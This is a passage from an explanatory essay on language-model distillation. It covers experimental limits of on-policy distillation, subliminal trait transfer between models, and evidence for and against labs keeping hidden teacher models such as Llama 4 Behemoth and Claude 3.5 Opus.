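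On-policy distillation can also fail completely. Li and colleagues took a 1.5B student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and tried two teachers for it: the 7B model from the same DeepSeek series, and a copy of the student that had gone through additional reinforcement learning. The 7B model scored slightly higher on mathematics tests than the 1.5B teacher, but the student didn't improve at all when it learned from the 7B model. With the 1.5B teacher, the student made up more than 80 percent of the difference between its score and the teacher's.

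They then ran the experiment in reverse, using the improved 1.5B model as the student and the 7B model as the teacher. The student lost nearly everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, even though its teacher was larger and scored higher. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect.

Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must have learned something the student's training didn't cover. The 7B and 1.5B models in DeepSeek's series were trained on the same R1 examples, so the larger one had little new to teach the smaller one. When the researchers used a 7B teacher that had gone through more reinforcement learning, the student improved much more.

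The teacher and student must also assign high probability to similar next tokens. A 1.7B student learned more from a 4B teacher whose way of working through problems was similar to its own than from another 4B teacher with comparable scores. The researchers could reduce such a mismatch by training the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before having the teacher grade the student's own.

A teacher's token probabilities can differ from its student's for reasons unrelated to correctness. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the difference may be only about style, or that the teacher's probabilities may favour a different approach to the whole problem. Training the student to match the teacher in these cases doesn't necessarily help it reach the right answer.

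Results also vary from task to task. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the standard method broke down partway through training on a logic puzzle, and the student never caught up with its teacher. With a modified method, a 0.6B student eventually did better on the puzzle than its 8B teacher, but success on one narrow task is little evidence of general ability.

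These results are a reason to doubt that a bigger model alone benefits a lab. A large model may teach a small one poorly if both trained on the same material, and better reinforcement learning may make a model of the small one's size a good teacher.

### Where students fall behind

Students seem to keep less of their teacher's ability in subjects they didn't practise. In the Qwen comparison, on-policy distillation beat reinforcement learning by 7 to 10 points on the two AIME contests and LiveCodeBench. It won by only 2 points on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions were mostly outside the mathematics and programming material. Similarly, for R1's 32B student, distillation closed 78 percent of the gap on AIME but 43 percent on GPQA Diamond.

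Developers' comparisons give little evidence of how well students keep a teacher's knowledge of rare facts. DeepSeek tested R1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and it answered 30.1 percent correctly. But the company's table of student scores covers only mathematics, science and programming.

Distillation seems to have left most of the knowledge gap between Qwen's large and small models in place, though the evidence is indirect. On MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in many languages, the 235B model scored 86.7 and the 4B model 71.4 before any strong-to-weak distillation, a gap of 15.3 points. In the finished models, the gap was 11.0 points in Spanish and 15.9 in Arabic. The test conditions differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. A lasting gap is plausible because a small model has fewer parameters in which to store facts, and distillation can't teach it a fact that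 the distillation material never mentions.

On-policy distillation may make this worse. *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes that its loss penalises a student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but not for leaving out what the teacher would. Suppose the teacher solves a type of problem by a common method 99 percent of the time and a rare one 1 percent of the time, while the student uses the rare method once in a million attempts. The on-policy loss is about 0.010. With soft targets of the kind Hinton and colleagues used, at temperature 1, the excess loss is about 0.082, so the penalty for losing the rare method is about eight times as large. This is only a calculation, and none of these studies measured how much rare knowledge students lose this way.

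In Qwen's results on RULER, which tests how well a model retrieves information from long inputs, the 4B model trails the 235B model by 2.6 points with 4,000 tokens of input and by 24.6 points with 128,000. Small size, rather than distillation, is probably the main cause. In the older Qwen2.5 series, the gap between the 7B and 72B models grows from 1.0 to 33.3 points over the same range.

**Long answers** are a problem for distillation. Li and colleagues collected student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. After the student's first 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuation was more accurate than the student's by 37 percentage points. After 16,000 tokens, the teacher's advantage had fallen to 2 points, because the text was by then so different from anything the teacher would have written.

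The researchers kept only very long answers, which makes the decline look somewhat worse than it would be in general, because a small model often writes at great length when its reasoning has gone wrong. But they found a similar problem in training. Students learned best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable, starting with the last part of the answer.

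Li and colleagues doubt that the method will extend easily to agent tasks, in which a model takes a long series of actions. *Muted Distillation* applies it to such tasks and grades the student's text in each turn separately. This keeps each graded passage shorter, but the history before it still contains the student's earlier mistakes.

A student could therefore match its teacher on short contest problems and still be much worse at a project that takes many hours. Most of the tests above would not detect that difference.

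### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Students may also pick up things that nobody meant to teach them. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could pass on a preference through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats it. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a student on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

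Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. A plausible explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes, and when a student with the same starting parameters learns to write those numbers, it changes in the same direction. In a model with different starting parameters, the same numbers have no particular connection to cats.

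The effect also appears to be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one experiment the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf, which an untrained student mentioned in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training with an opening instruction that identified the assistant as ChatGPT, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers with the same instruction and 13.0 percent without it. The effect also weakened when the researchers added too many or too few parameters, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. However, they tested only open models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, which they trained through a service whose details OpenAI doesn't publish.

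Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. A large teacher and a small student normally don't, because models of different sizes can't begin with the same parameters. The condition can be met when the teachers are specialist copies of a single model, as in *Branch and Consolidate*. Subliminal learning is therefore a possible concern for that practice, but not a promising way for outsiders to detect a large hidden teacher from its student's habits.

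### The size of the teachers tested

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Those in Li and colleagues' experiments had at most 7 billion parameters. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) mainly uses a 4B teacher and a 1.7B student. It also tests a 235B teacher with a 30B student, an unusually large pair for academic work, but only on mathematics. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is on public sale, has nearly seven times as many parameters as the larger teacher. The withheld models that reports describe may be larger still.

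R1 is the largest teacher here that outsiders can compare with its student, because DeepSeek released both. Outsiders cannot make this comparison when a company releases only the student. A high score would not prove that a model had a teacher, since the DAPO model, trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored slightly higher than R1's student of the same size.

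## Teachers that developers have named

Several developers have said in their own documents that they used one model to teach another, and most of the teachers they name are on sale or free to download. The clear exception is Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in April 2025 and never released.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta lets anyone download the parameters of its Llama models, so for this family the equivalent of a sale is a public release. On 5 April 2025 the company released two mixture-of-experts models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which it called their teacher. The announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives these sizes:

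| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Yes |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Yes |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | 16 | No |

Accounts of Behemoth differ on the number of experts, but Meta consistently gives 16. The figure of 128 belongs to Maverick.

In the opening summary of its Llama 4 announcement, Meta credits distillation from Behemoth for the quality of both Scout and Maverick. In the technical part, it says Behemoth was the right choice to teach "the smaller Llama 4 models" but describes the procedure only for Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title as the announcement, also separates the claim about both models from the description of Maverick's training.

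Meta trained Maverick by codistillation, taking soft targets from Behemoth while Behemoth was itself in pretraining. Behemoth was already producing probabilities for the next token as it processed text for its own training, so Meta could reuse them for Maverick with little extra computation. Running a finished Behemoth over Maverick's training text would have taken almost six times as much computation as training Maverick, because Behemoth takes about 576 billion operations (2 × 288 billion) to process a token, while training Maverick on that token takes about 102 billion (6 × 17 billion). Meta says codistillation covered most of Maverick's training data, and that it ran Behemoth separately over text it added later.

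The drawback is that a half-trained teacher gives worse probabilities than a finished one. Meta's loss combined the soft targets with hard targets, meaning the tokens that really came next, and changed the balance between them during training. The simplest loss that fits this description is

$$L(t) = \alpha(t)\, H(p, q) + \big(1-\alpha(t)\big)\, H(y, q)$$

where $t$ is the point reached in training and the other symbols are those of Hinton and colleagues, who kept $\alpha$ fixed. A natural schedule would rely mostly on the real text at first and more on Behemoth as it improved. That is a guess, because Meta's announcement gives neither the schedule nor the reason for it.

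Behemoth took a lot of compute to train. In its passage on Behemoth's pretraining, Meta mentions more than 30 trillion training tokens and 32,000 GPUs that each performed 390 trillion operations a second. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or 37 million GPU-hours, which is seven weeks of continuous use of those GPUs. The survey quotes Meta's figure for Scout and Maverick together as 7.38 million GPU-hours. By this estimate, pretraining the teacher took about five times as many GPU-hours as pretraining its two students combined. Meta planned to release Behemoth as well, and that much compute would be hard to justify for the students alone.

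It is unclear whether the students gained much from codistillation. Meta reports "substantial quality improvements" but gives no figures, and it didn't publish a Maverick trained without Behemoth for comparison. Maverick scored 69.8 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.0 for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of the year before. That is a big gain for a model with 17 billion active parameters, but Meta had also changed the architecture, the data and the reinforcement learning.

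Meta said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. It also called Behemoth state of the art among non-reasoning models in mathematics, multilingual tests and image tests. That comparison excludes reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which do especially well at mathematics.

Outsiders couldn't test Behemoth, so these claims are only as reliable as Meta's reporting. In the same announcement, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a leaderboard on which users vote between anonymous answers. That score came from an experimental chat version, and the version of Maverick released for download ranked far lower. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had tuned the submitted version for the leaderboard.

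### Why Meta held it back

In late April 2025 Zuckerberg was still describing Behemoth as a coming release. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it Meta's first model at the frontier and said the company was working out how an ordinary developer could use something so big, perhaps by distilling it into models of a reasonable size. He thought nobody would want to run Behemoth itself in a consumer product.

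The first report of trouble came about two weeks later. According to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), a Wall Street Journal story, Meta had planned internally to release Behemoth in April, then moved the date to June, and had now postponed it to the autumn or later. People familiar with the matter said engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release, and some worried it wouldn't live up to Meta's public claims about it. A Meta spokesman declined to comment.

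In July The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the discussion, reported that leaders of Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead (excerpted in OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*). According to *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana, the Times had also heard that Meta finished training Behemoth, delayed it because of underwhelming internal results, and stopped testing it when the new lab started. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would keep releasing leading open models, but said, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically".

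Meta does not seem to have released Behemoth. The survey of January 2026 lists only Scout and Maverick as released, and Codersera's *Why Llama 4 is a disaster* says Meta had still given no timeline by April, though this is a company blog post and so a weak source. That month, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta would release open versions of its next models but keep some of the largest proprietary.

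The reports of disappointment come from anonymous sources, and repetition can make them look better supported than they are. For example, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) retells the Journal's story for Fortune. Still, sources told two newspapers much the same thing two months apart, and Meta didn't dispute it in its public replies.

Running costs are a less convincing explanation. Meta gives its models away, so other people would have paid most of the cost of running Behemoth. Meta had already released Llama 3.1 405B, which needs more computation per token than Behemoth because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Behemoth takes up much more memory, about 2 trillion bytes at one byte per parameter, but two of the eight-chip H200 servers in the earlier cost example would hold it. Zuckerberg's worry about size explains why Meta wouldn't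 put Behemoth in WhatsApp, but not why it didn't let researchers and companies with their own servers download it.

The chip-industry firm SemiAnalysis has offered a technical account of what went wrong. Dylan Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, present it as their belief and cite no named engineer, but it is specific:

- **Attention.** To handle long texts cheaply, Behemoth divided them into fixed blocks, and in most layers a token could use only the earlier tokens in its own block. A chain of reasoning that ran past the end of a block lost much of what came before.
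- **Routing.** Meta began with a design in which each expert picks the tokens it will process, which keeps all the experts equally busy in training. It works badly when the model generates text, because each user then supplies only one new token at a time. Meta switched to the usual design partway through, and the model ended up worse than one trained that way from the start.
- **Data.** Meta also replaced its public web data mid-run with text from its own crawler, and the team had trouble cleaning it and removing duplicates.

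A model with these faults could still be a useful teacher, because a student that learns from soft targets doesn't have to copy the architecture that produced them. A teacher that handles ordinary passages well can supply good soft targets even if it can't follow its own reasoning for 20,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis says Meta avoided some of Behemoth's flaws by distilling it into Maverick and Scout, although it doesn't rate either student as the best for its size.

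Three of the four claims in the usual story about hidden teachers are therefore true of Behemoth. Meta had a larger model, didn't release it, and used it to train a public model. The evidence is against the fourth claim, that the hidden model was much more capable, because Meta reportedly withheld Behemoth for not being enough of an improvement.

### Google's unnamed teachers

Google also says that it distils models, but it doesn't identify the teachers. Its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that the smaller models in the series, "Flash size and below", use distillation, as the Gemini 1.5 series did. Flash is Google's fast, cheap line, and Pro is the larger model.

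The one detail the report gives of the method is that Google stores an approximation of the teacher's probabilities, with only $k$ entries at each position instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. It doesn't give the value of $k$. With $k = 100$, the 200 petabytes of soft targets in the earlier storage example would shrink to about 0.6 petabytes, at two bytes for each probability and four to identify each token. Google says this still multiplies the demands on storage and data transfer by $k$ compared with ordinary training, but that the gain in quality is worth it.

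Gemini 2.5 Pro is the obvious candidate for the teacher, since Google was selling it and described it in the report as the company's most capable model yet. But Google's description of the method doesn't rule out an unreleased model.

Google's Gemma models, which anyone can download, raise the same question. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training the smaller models to match the probabilities of "a large model used as a teacher". The loss uses only these soft targets, without the hard-target term that Meta kept. From the description, the teacher could be either the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, or a closed Gemini model.

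Google's most informative statement comes from a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, on 12 February 2026. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist and one of the three researchers who named distillation in 2015, was asked how Google balances its best models against its cheap ones. He said it needs both, because to make a strong small model by distillation "you have to have the frontier model" first.

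Gemini Pro, which is on public sale, meets Dean's requirement for a frontier model, so his statement doesn't imply that labs keep a hidden one. In the same answer, he described the high-end model as something customers use for deep reasoning and hard mathematics. His requirement is also stricter than the experiments support, since the DAPO model matched R1's student without a teacher.

Google originally planned three model sizes, Flash, Pro and Ultra. Later in the interview, the hosts relayed a listener's question about whether the company was keeping Ultra unreleased and distilling from it. Dean replied that Google has many kinds of models and that some internal ones are "not necessarily meant to be released or served". He added that Google can also distil from its Pro-scale model into Flash.

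The "as well" suggests that Google also distils from internal models. This is probably the closest any senior figure at Google has come to confirming an unsold teacher. But he neither confirmed nor denied that a newer Ultra exists, and an internal model could be an experiment, a specialist in one subject or a reward model, for example. His answer makes it more likely that Google has a large unsold teacher, but doesn't prove it.

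Dean also said that distillation can bring a small model very close to the performance of the largest one, and that for several generations the new Flash had matched or beaten the previous generation's Pro. The second claim is easier to check, since Google sells both lines. But the comparison doesn't show how much Flash gained from its teacher, because each generation also brings better data and methods.

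### Amazon Nova Premier

Amazon began selling Nova Premier in April 2025 through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. It marketed Nova Premier as its most capable model for complex tasks and as a teacher for smaller models. A customer supplies prompts typical of its own work, Nova Premier writes the answers, and Bedrock trains a smaller Nova model on them. The customer then runs the smaller model, which costs less than Nova Premier.

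Here the student is a customer's private version of a smaller model, such as one that sorts a company's support requests. Amazon had begun selling the standard versions of those smaller models months earlier. Its marketing of Nova Premier is therefore little evidence of how it trained the standard versions, but it shows that a company can earn money from a teacher directly.

### Which teachers were on sale

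| Teacher | Students | What the students learned from | Could outsiders use the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | Six Qwen and Llama models | Written answers | Yes |
| Largest Qwen3 models | Smaller Qwen3 models | Written answers and token probabilities | Yes |
| Amazon Nova Premier | Customers' versions of smaller Nova models | Written answers | Yes |
| Unnamed Google model | Gemini models of Flash size and below | Soft targets | Unknown |
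| Unnamed Google model | Smaller Gemma 2 models | Soft targets | Unknown |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Maverick and, by Meta's summary, Scout | Soft and hard targets for Maverick | No |

DeepSeek offers the merged V4 models but not the specialist models that taught them, so V4 could loosely count as a second case of a developer not offering its teachers. But the specialists were narrow experts trained to be combined into one model, so they are poor evidence that a developer is holding back a larger and generally better model.

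Developers freely acknowledge distillation when the teacher is also a product. Of the teachers they have named, Behemoth is the only large general model that outsiders couldn't use. That doesn't show that such teachers are rare, because a company has little reason to mention a model it keeps private and may prefer that rivals not know about it, whereas it gains something by calling a model it sells a teacher, as Amazon did. Meta named Behemoth when it expected to release it. Had Meta decided earlier to keep the model internal, it might have described Maverick as the student of an unnamed large model, as Google does with its smaller models.

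### What the documents leave out

Meta is unusual in giving its teacher's size. Google describes distillation for Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 2 without naming the teacher or giving its parameter count.

Meta also doesn't say how much of its students' training text, if any, Behemoth wrote. It says Behemoth supplied soft targets for Maverick's training data, but a teacher can produce soft targets for text written by people.

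It is even harder to trace which models scored the training data or the answers of a smaller model. To prepare Maverick's later training, Meta had "Llama models" judge which examples were easy and removed more than half of the data they had tagged. Meta doesn't say whether Behemoth was one of the judges. Google describes distillation only for Flash and smaller models, but says in the same report that Gemini 2.5's reinforcement learning used rewards generated by models. Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore have learned from another model's judgements, even though Google doesn't list it among its distilled models.

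## Reports about Claude 3.5 Opus

Meta itself said that Behemoth was a teacher. Whether Claude 3.5 Opus taught a smaller model is harder to judge, because the claim comes from outside Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied at least part of it.

### A promised model that never appeared

In March 2024 Anthropic released three models: Haiku, which was small and cheap, Sonnet, which was mid-sized, and Opus, the largest. In June it began a new generation with the mid-sized model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic set a price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and promised Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year".

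Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already better than Claude 3 Opus. It solved 64 percent of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38 percent for the older model, and ran twice as fast. So a new Opus would have to be clearly better than 3.5 Sonnet, not just better than Claude 3 Opus.

On 22 October Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Haiku and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept the same name. The announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Anthropic, 2024), doesn't mention 3.5 Opus. The same day, in an aside in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison guessed that Anthropic might have cancelled 3.5 Opus. That month he and others also noticed that Anthropic had removed the promise of the model from some of its web pages.

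Amodei said on 11 November that "the plan is still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He wouldn't give a date.

Two days later Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, that the model was late and disappointing. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic was having trouble developing 3.5 Opus. One of them said the trained model did better on tests than the older version, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run. A spokesperson said Anthropic had removed the wording as a marketing decision, so that its website would show only available and benchmarked models.

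Later accounts made this evidence sound stronger than it was. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the report of disappointing results to "anonymous sources inside the company". Bloomberg hadn't said that its sources worked at Anthropic, and only one of them had described the results.

### SemiAnalysis's account

On 11 December Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a different explanation. They wrote that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it "performed well", improving as much as its size would predict. According to them, Anthropic kept the model and used it to improve 3.5 Sonnet by generating synthetic data and helping with reward modelling, a form of scoring. They also credited data from users. The upgraded Sonnet was much better but cost about as much to run as before, so in their view Anthropic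 had no economic reason to sell Opus.

The passage cites no source, named or anonymous, for any of this. It dismisses contrary reports as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

Outsiders can at least check that the upgraded Sonnet was better. These scores, in percent, come from the *Model Card Addendum* that Anthropic published with the upgrade. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software, TAU-bench tests how well it serves simulated customers, and MMLU tests broad knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

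| Test | Claude 3 Opus | 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.2 | 33.4 | 49.0 |
| TAU-bench, airline tasks | 34.5 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.4 | 59.4 | 65.0 |
| MMLU | 86.8 | 88.7 | 88.7 |

The biggest gain was in programming, where software can check the answers, and the MMLU score didn't change. Both versions also have the same knowledge cutoff, April 2024. One would expect this if Anthropic had kept the same pretrained model and given it more training afterwards, although Amodei told Fridman that the improvements came from pretraining as well.

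This pattern could come from a large teacher writing solutions that Anthropic then filtered with tests, or from reinforcement learning on the same kinds of problems without a teacher. The scores therefore fit SemiAnalysis's account but don't favour it over the alternative.

Anthropic offered the upgraded Sonnet at the same price and speed as the June version, which would be strange for a much larger model. This counts against another rumour of the time, that the upgraded Sonnet was a half-trained 3.5 Opus.

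### What Amodei denied

On 29 January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, contrary to "some rumors", Anthropic had not trained 3.5 Sonnet "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". He was arguing that DeepSeek's low training costs were less remarkable than they looked, and he put the cost of training Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. The denial mattered to that argument because if Anthropic had used a much more expensive model to train Sonnet, readers could reasonably have added some of that model's cost to Sonnet's.

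Two models were called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Amodei didn't say which one he meant. His dates fit the June version. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, which means between late January and late April 2024, and that Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. SemiAnalysis was writing about the October version. Anthropic must have done at least some of that version's training after April, since otherwise it would have had the better model ready in June and launched the worse one.

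Other parts of the essay fit the October version better. Amodei wrote that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" in many tests, at a time when the October version was the current one. *Anthropic CEO*, a commentary posted on Hugging Face, complains that he used the first Sonnet's age and the second's coding ability in his comparison with DeepSeek's model. The rumours also point to the October version. Willison recalled rumours that Sonnet was a distilled version of another model, and the best-known claim of that kind came from SemiAnalysis. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took the denial to cover synthetic data from unreleased models such as 3.5 Opus.

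Amodei and SemiAnalysis contradict each other if he meant both versions, but both can be right if he meant only the June version. In that case, his denial would not address the rumour most readers had in mind. The dates are the most specific evidence in his essay, and they favour the narrower reading. But he was writing about costs and may not have thought about the difference between the versions. His denial makes SemiAnalysis's claim less likely but doesn't refute it.

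Even on the narrow reading, the words "in any way" in Amodei's denial cover soft targets, synthetic data and scoring. "A larger or more expensive model" includes Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had been selling since March at five times Sonnet's price. If Amodei is right, Anthropic made a mid-sized model that beat its own largest one within about three months, without using the larger model to train it. Scoring doesn't require a larger model, since Amodei told Fridman that Anthropic also has a method of training a model "against itself". So when a small model overtakes a large one, outsiders can't assume that the large one taught it.

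The denial doesn't cover whether 3.5 Opus existed, how good it was, or whether it helped train Claude 3.5 Haiku or any later model. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies sometimes use their spare chips on larger models that aren't ready for release or that "needed more than one try to get right". He didn't name 3.5 Opus, but the description fits Bloomberg's account of it.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have settled the matter since. It never released a model called Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

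### Lee's price argument

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thought that Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis could both be right. In December 2024, in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, he noted that they agreed that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and decided not to release it, and differed only about the reason. Lee thought the model could have disappointed its makers and still been useful for improving Sonnet.

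They also seem to disagree about whether the model was as good as its size should have made it, though they may have been measuring different things. In the earlier cost example, a model ten times as large as another had a loss only 2.2 percent lower, as the scaling law predicts. A researcher could say such a model had scaled properly, while a colleague who had to sell it could say it wasn't much better for the money.

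Lee then argued from prices that Claude 3.5 Opus probably wasn't that good. Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI had just started selling a $200-a-month subscription for its best reasoning model, so some customers would clearly pay a lot for better answers. Lee reasoned that if Anthropic had a dramatically better model, it would have sold it at whatever price made it profitable.

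The most serious objection is the limited supply of chips. If Anthropic was short of hardware and 3.5 Opus needed ten times as much computing per token as Sonnet, it would have had to charge at least $150 per million output tokens to earn as much from the same chips as it did with Sonnet. Customers might not have paid that for a model that was only moderately better. Chips were scarce at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company faced "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" about its computing power, NDTV reports.

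But a chip shortage doesn't explain why nobody could buy the model at any price, because a lab can limit demand by charging more and serve a few customers without using many chips. Anthropic was still serving Claude 3 Opus, at five times the price of a Sonnet model that scored higher on every test in the table. It could presumably have moved some of the chips running Claude 3 Opus to 3.5 Opus, unless the new model was far larger.

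Using 3.5 Opus as a teacher wouldn't have kept it off the market for long either, because a lab can generate the training text and then sell the model. In the cost example, writing a trillion tokens of training text took less than 2 percent as many operations as training the teacher. With efficient batching, the real cost was about 8 percent of the cost of training the teacher.

**Fear of copying** fits the facts less well. Patel and colleagues say that many open-source and Chinese developers caught up by training on text from GPT-4, so a lab had some reason to worry. Amodei discussed technical defences against distillation in a ChinaTalk interview (Schneider, 2025), published a week after his essay. But neither Bloomberg nor SemiAnalysis gives copying as the reason for withholding 3.5 Opus. Anthropic also sold the upgraded Sonnet to anyone who wanted it, so copiers still had access to whatever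 Sonnet had learned from Opus.

So Lee's argument is a good one against Anthropic having had a dramatically better model, but not against it having had a somewhat better one. A somewhat better model could easily have been worth less to Anthropic than the Sonnet tokens it would displace. Releasing it could also have hurt the company's reputation, since customers had waited months for it.

### Orion, Gemini Ultra and GPT-5

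Commentators soon applied the same explanation to Anthropic's competitors. Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI had finished a first round of training on Orion, a large unreleased model, in September 2024, that the model fell short of the company's hopes, and that release was unlikely before early 2025. SemiAnalysis rejected the claim that Orion was a failure. According to Understanding AI's summary, SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using Orion to write training data and judge smaller models' answers instead of releasing it.

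OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so Bloomberg's timing was about right, and any suggestion that OpenAI would keep Orion for internal use was wrong. OpenAI may still have used Orion to train other models, since a company can do that with a model it also sells. But the release is a reason to be cautious about SemiAnalysis's very similar account of 3.5 Opus.

Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model, in December 2023, and a year later it had released no successor of that size. It said that the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as 1.0 Ultra, and that the small Gemini 2.0 Flash then beat 1.5 Pro on important tests. Google may have trained a new Ultra and been distilling from it, but it could equally have trained one that disappointed, or decided not to train one because the smaller models were improving so quickly. Customers couldn't tell which of these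 had happened. Three people told Bloomberg that an upcoming Gemini model was falling short of Google's expectations, but they didn't say it was an Ultra.

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gave people another reason to suspect that labs had hidden teacher models. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with about 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. He warned that his estimates for the two newer models could easily be off by a factor of two. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled both from larger models. Six weeks later, Amodei denied this for at least the June version of Sonnet.

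The boldest extension came from Alberto Romero in January 2025, in The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*. Romero proposed that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it to itself, because it was worth more as a teacher than as a product. He called this "pure speculation" and said that he had no leaks to support it. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic trained 3.5 Opus, kept it, and distilled it into the upgraded Sonnet.
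2. OpenAI had the same problems, with disappointing training runs and the cost of serving 300 million people a week.
3. OpenAI's recent models were smaller and better than GPT-4, which suggested that they also had a teacher.
4. That teacher was probably GPT-5.

The first step relies almost entirely on SemiAnalysis, yet Romero writes that "we know" how Anthropic did it. The third assumes that a small model needs a teacher to get that good. Amodei denied this for 3.5 Sonnet a few weeks later. The dates are also a problem if the hidden teacher was Orion, the one large unreleased OpenAI model that reporters had described. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, four months before it finished Orion's first round of training. Codistillation could solve this problem, but Romero doesn't suggest it.

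He also suggested a motive unrelated to cost. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the technology Microsoft could license, so OpenAI might delay a very capable model to avoid deciding whether it counted as AGI. He immediately saw a weakness in this explanation. By his account, the two companies had defined AGI as a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, and a company that expected that much money from GPT-5 wouldn't mind losing Microsoft as a partner.

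Romero was right that OpenAI had a large model, Orion, that it wasn't selling in January 2025, but the company put it on sale by the end of February. He also thought it plausible that OpenAI would never release GPT-5, but it released a model with that name in August. The name is weak evidence against him, because OpenAI could call any model GPT-5 and keep the teacher hidden under another name. But if no release can count against the conjecture, it no longer predicts anything. The release of Orion counts against his broader prediction that labs would keep their largest models to themselves and give the public only the students.

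### How much depends on SemiAnalysis

Sources other than SemiAnalysis are enough to support the claim that Anthropic trained a larger model. Anthropic announced 3.5 Opus, Amodei said that it was still planned, and Bloomberg's source described its test results. SemiAnalysis adds some support because it contradicted Bloomberg about those results, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were only repeating Bloomberg's report. Anthropic's product list shows that it never sold a model called 3.5 Opus, but it isn't clear whether any part of that model went into Claude Opus 4.

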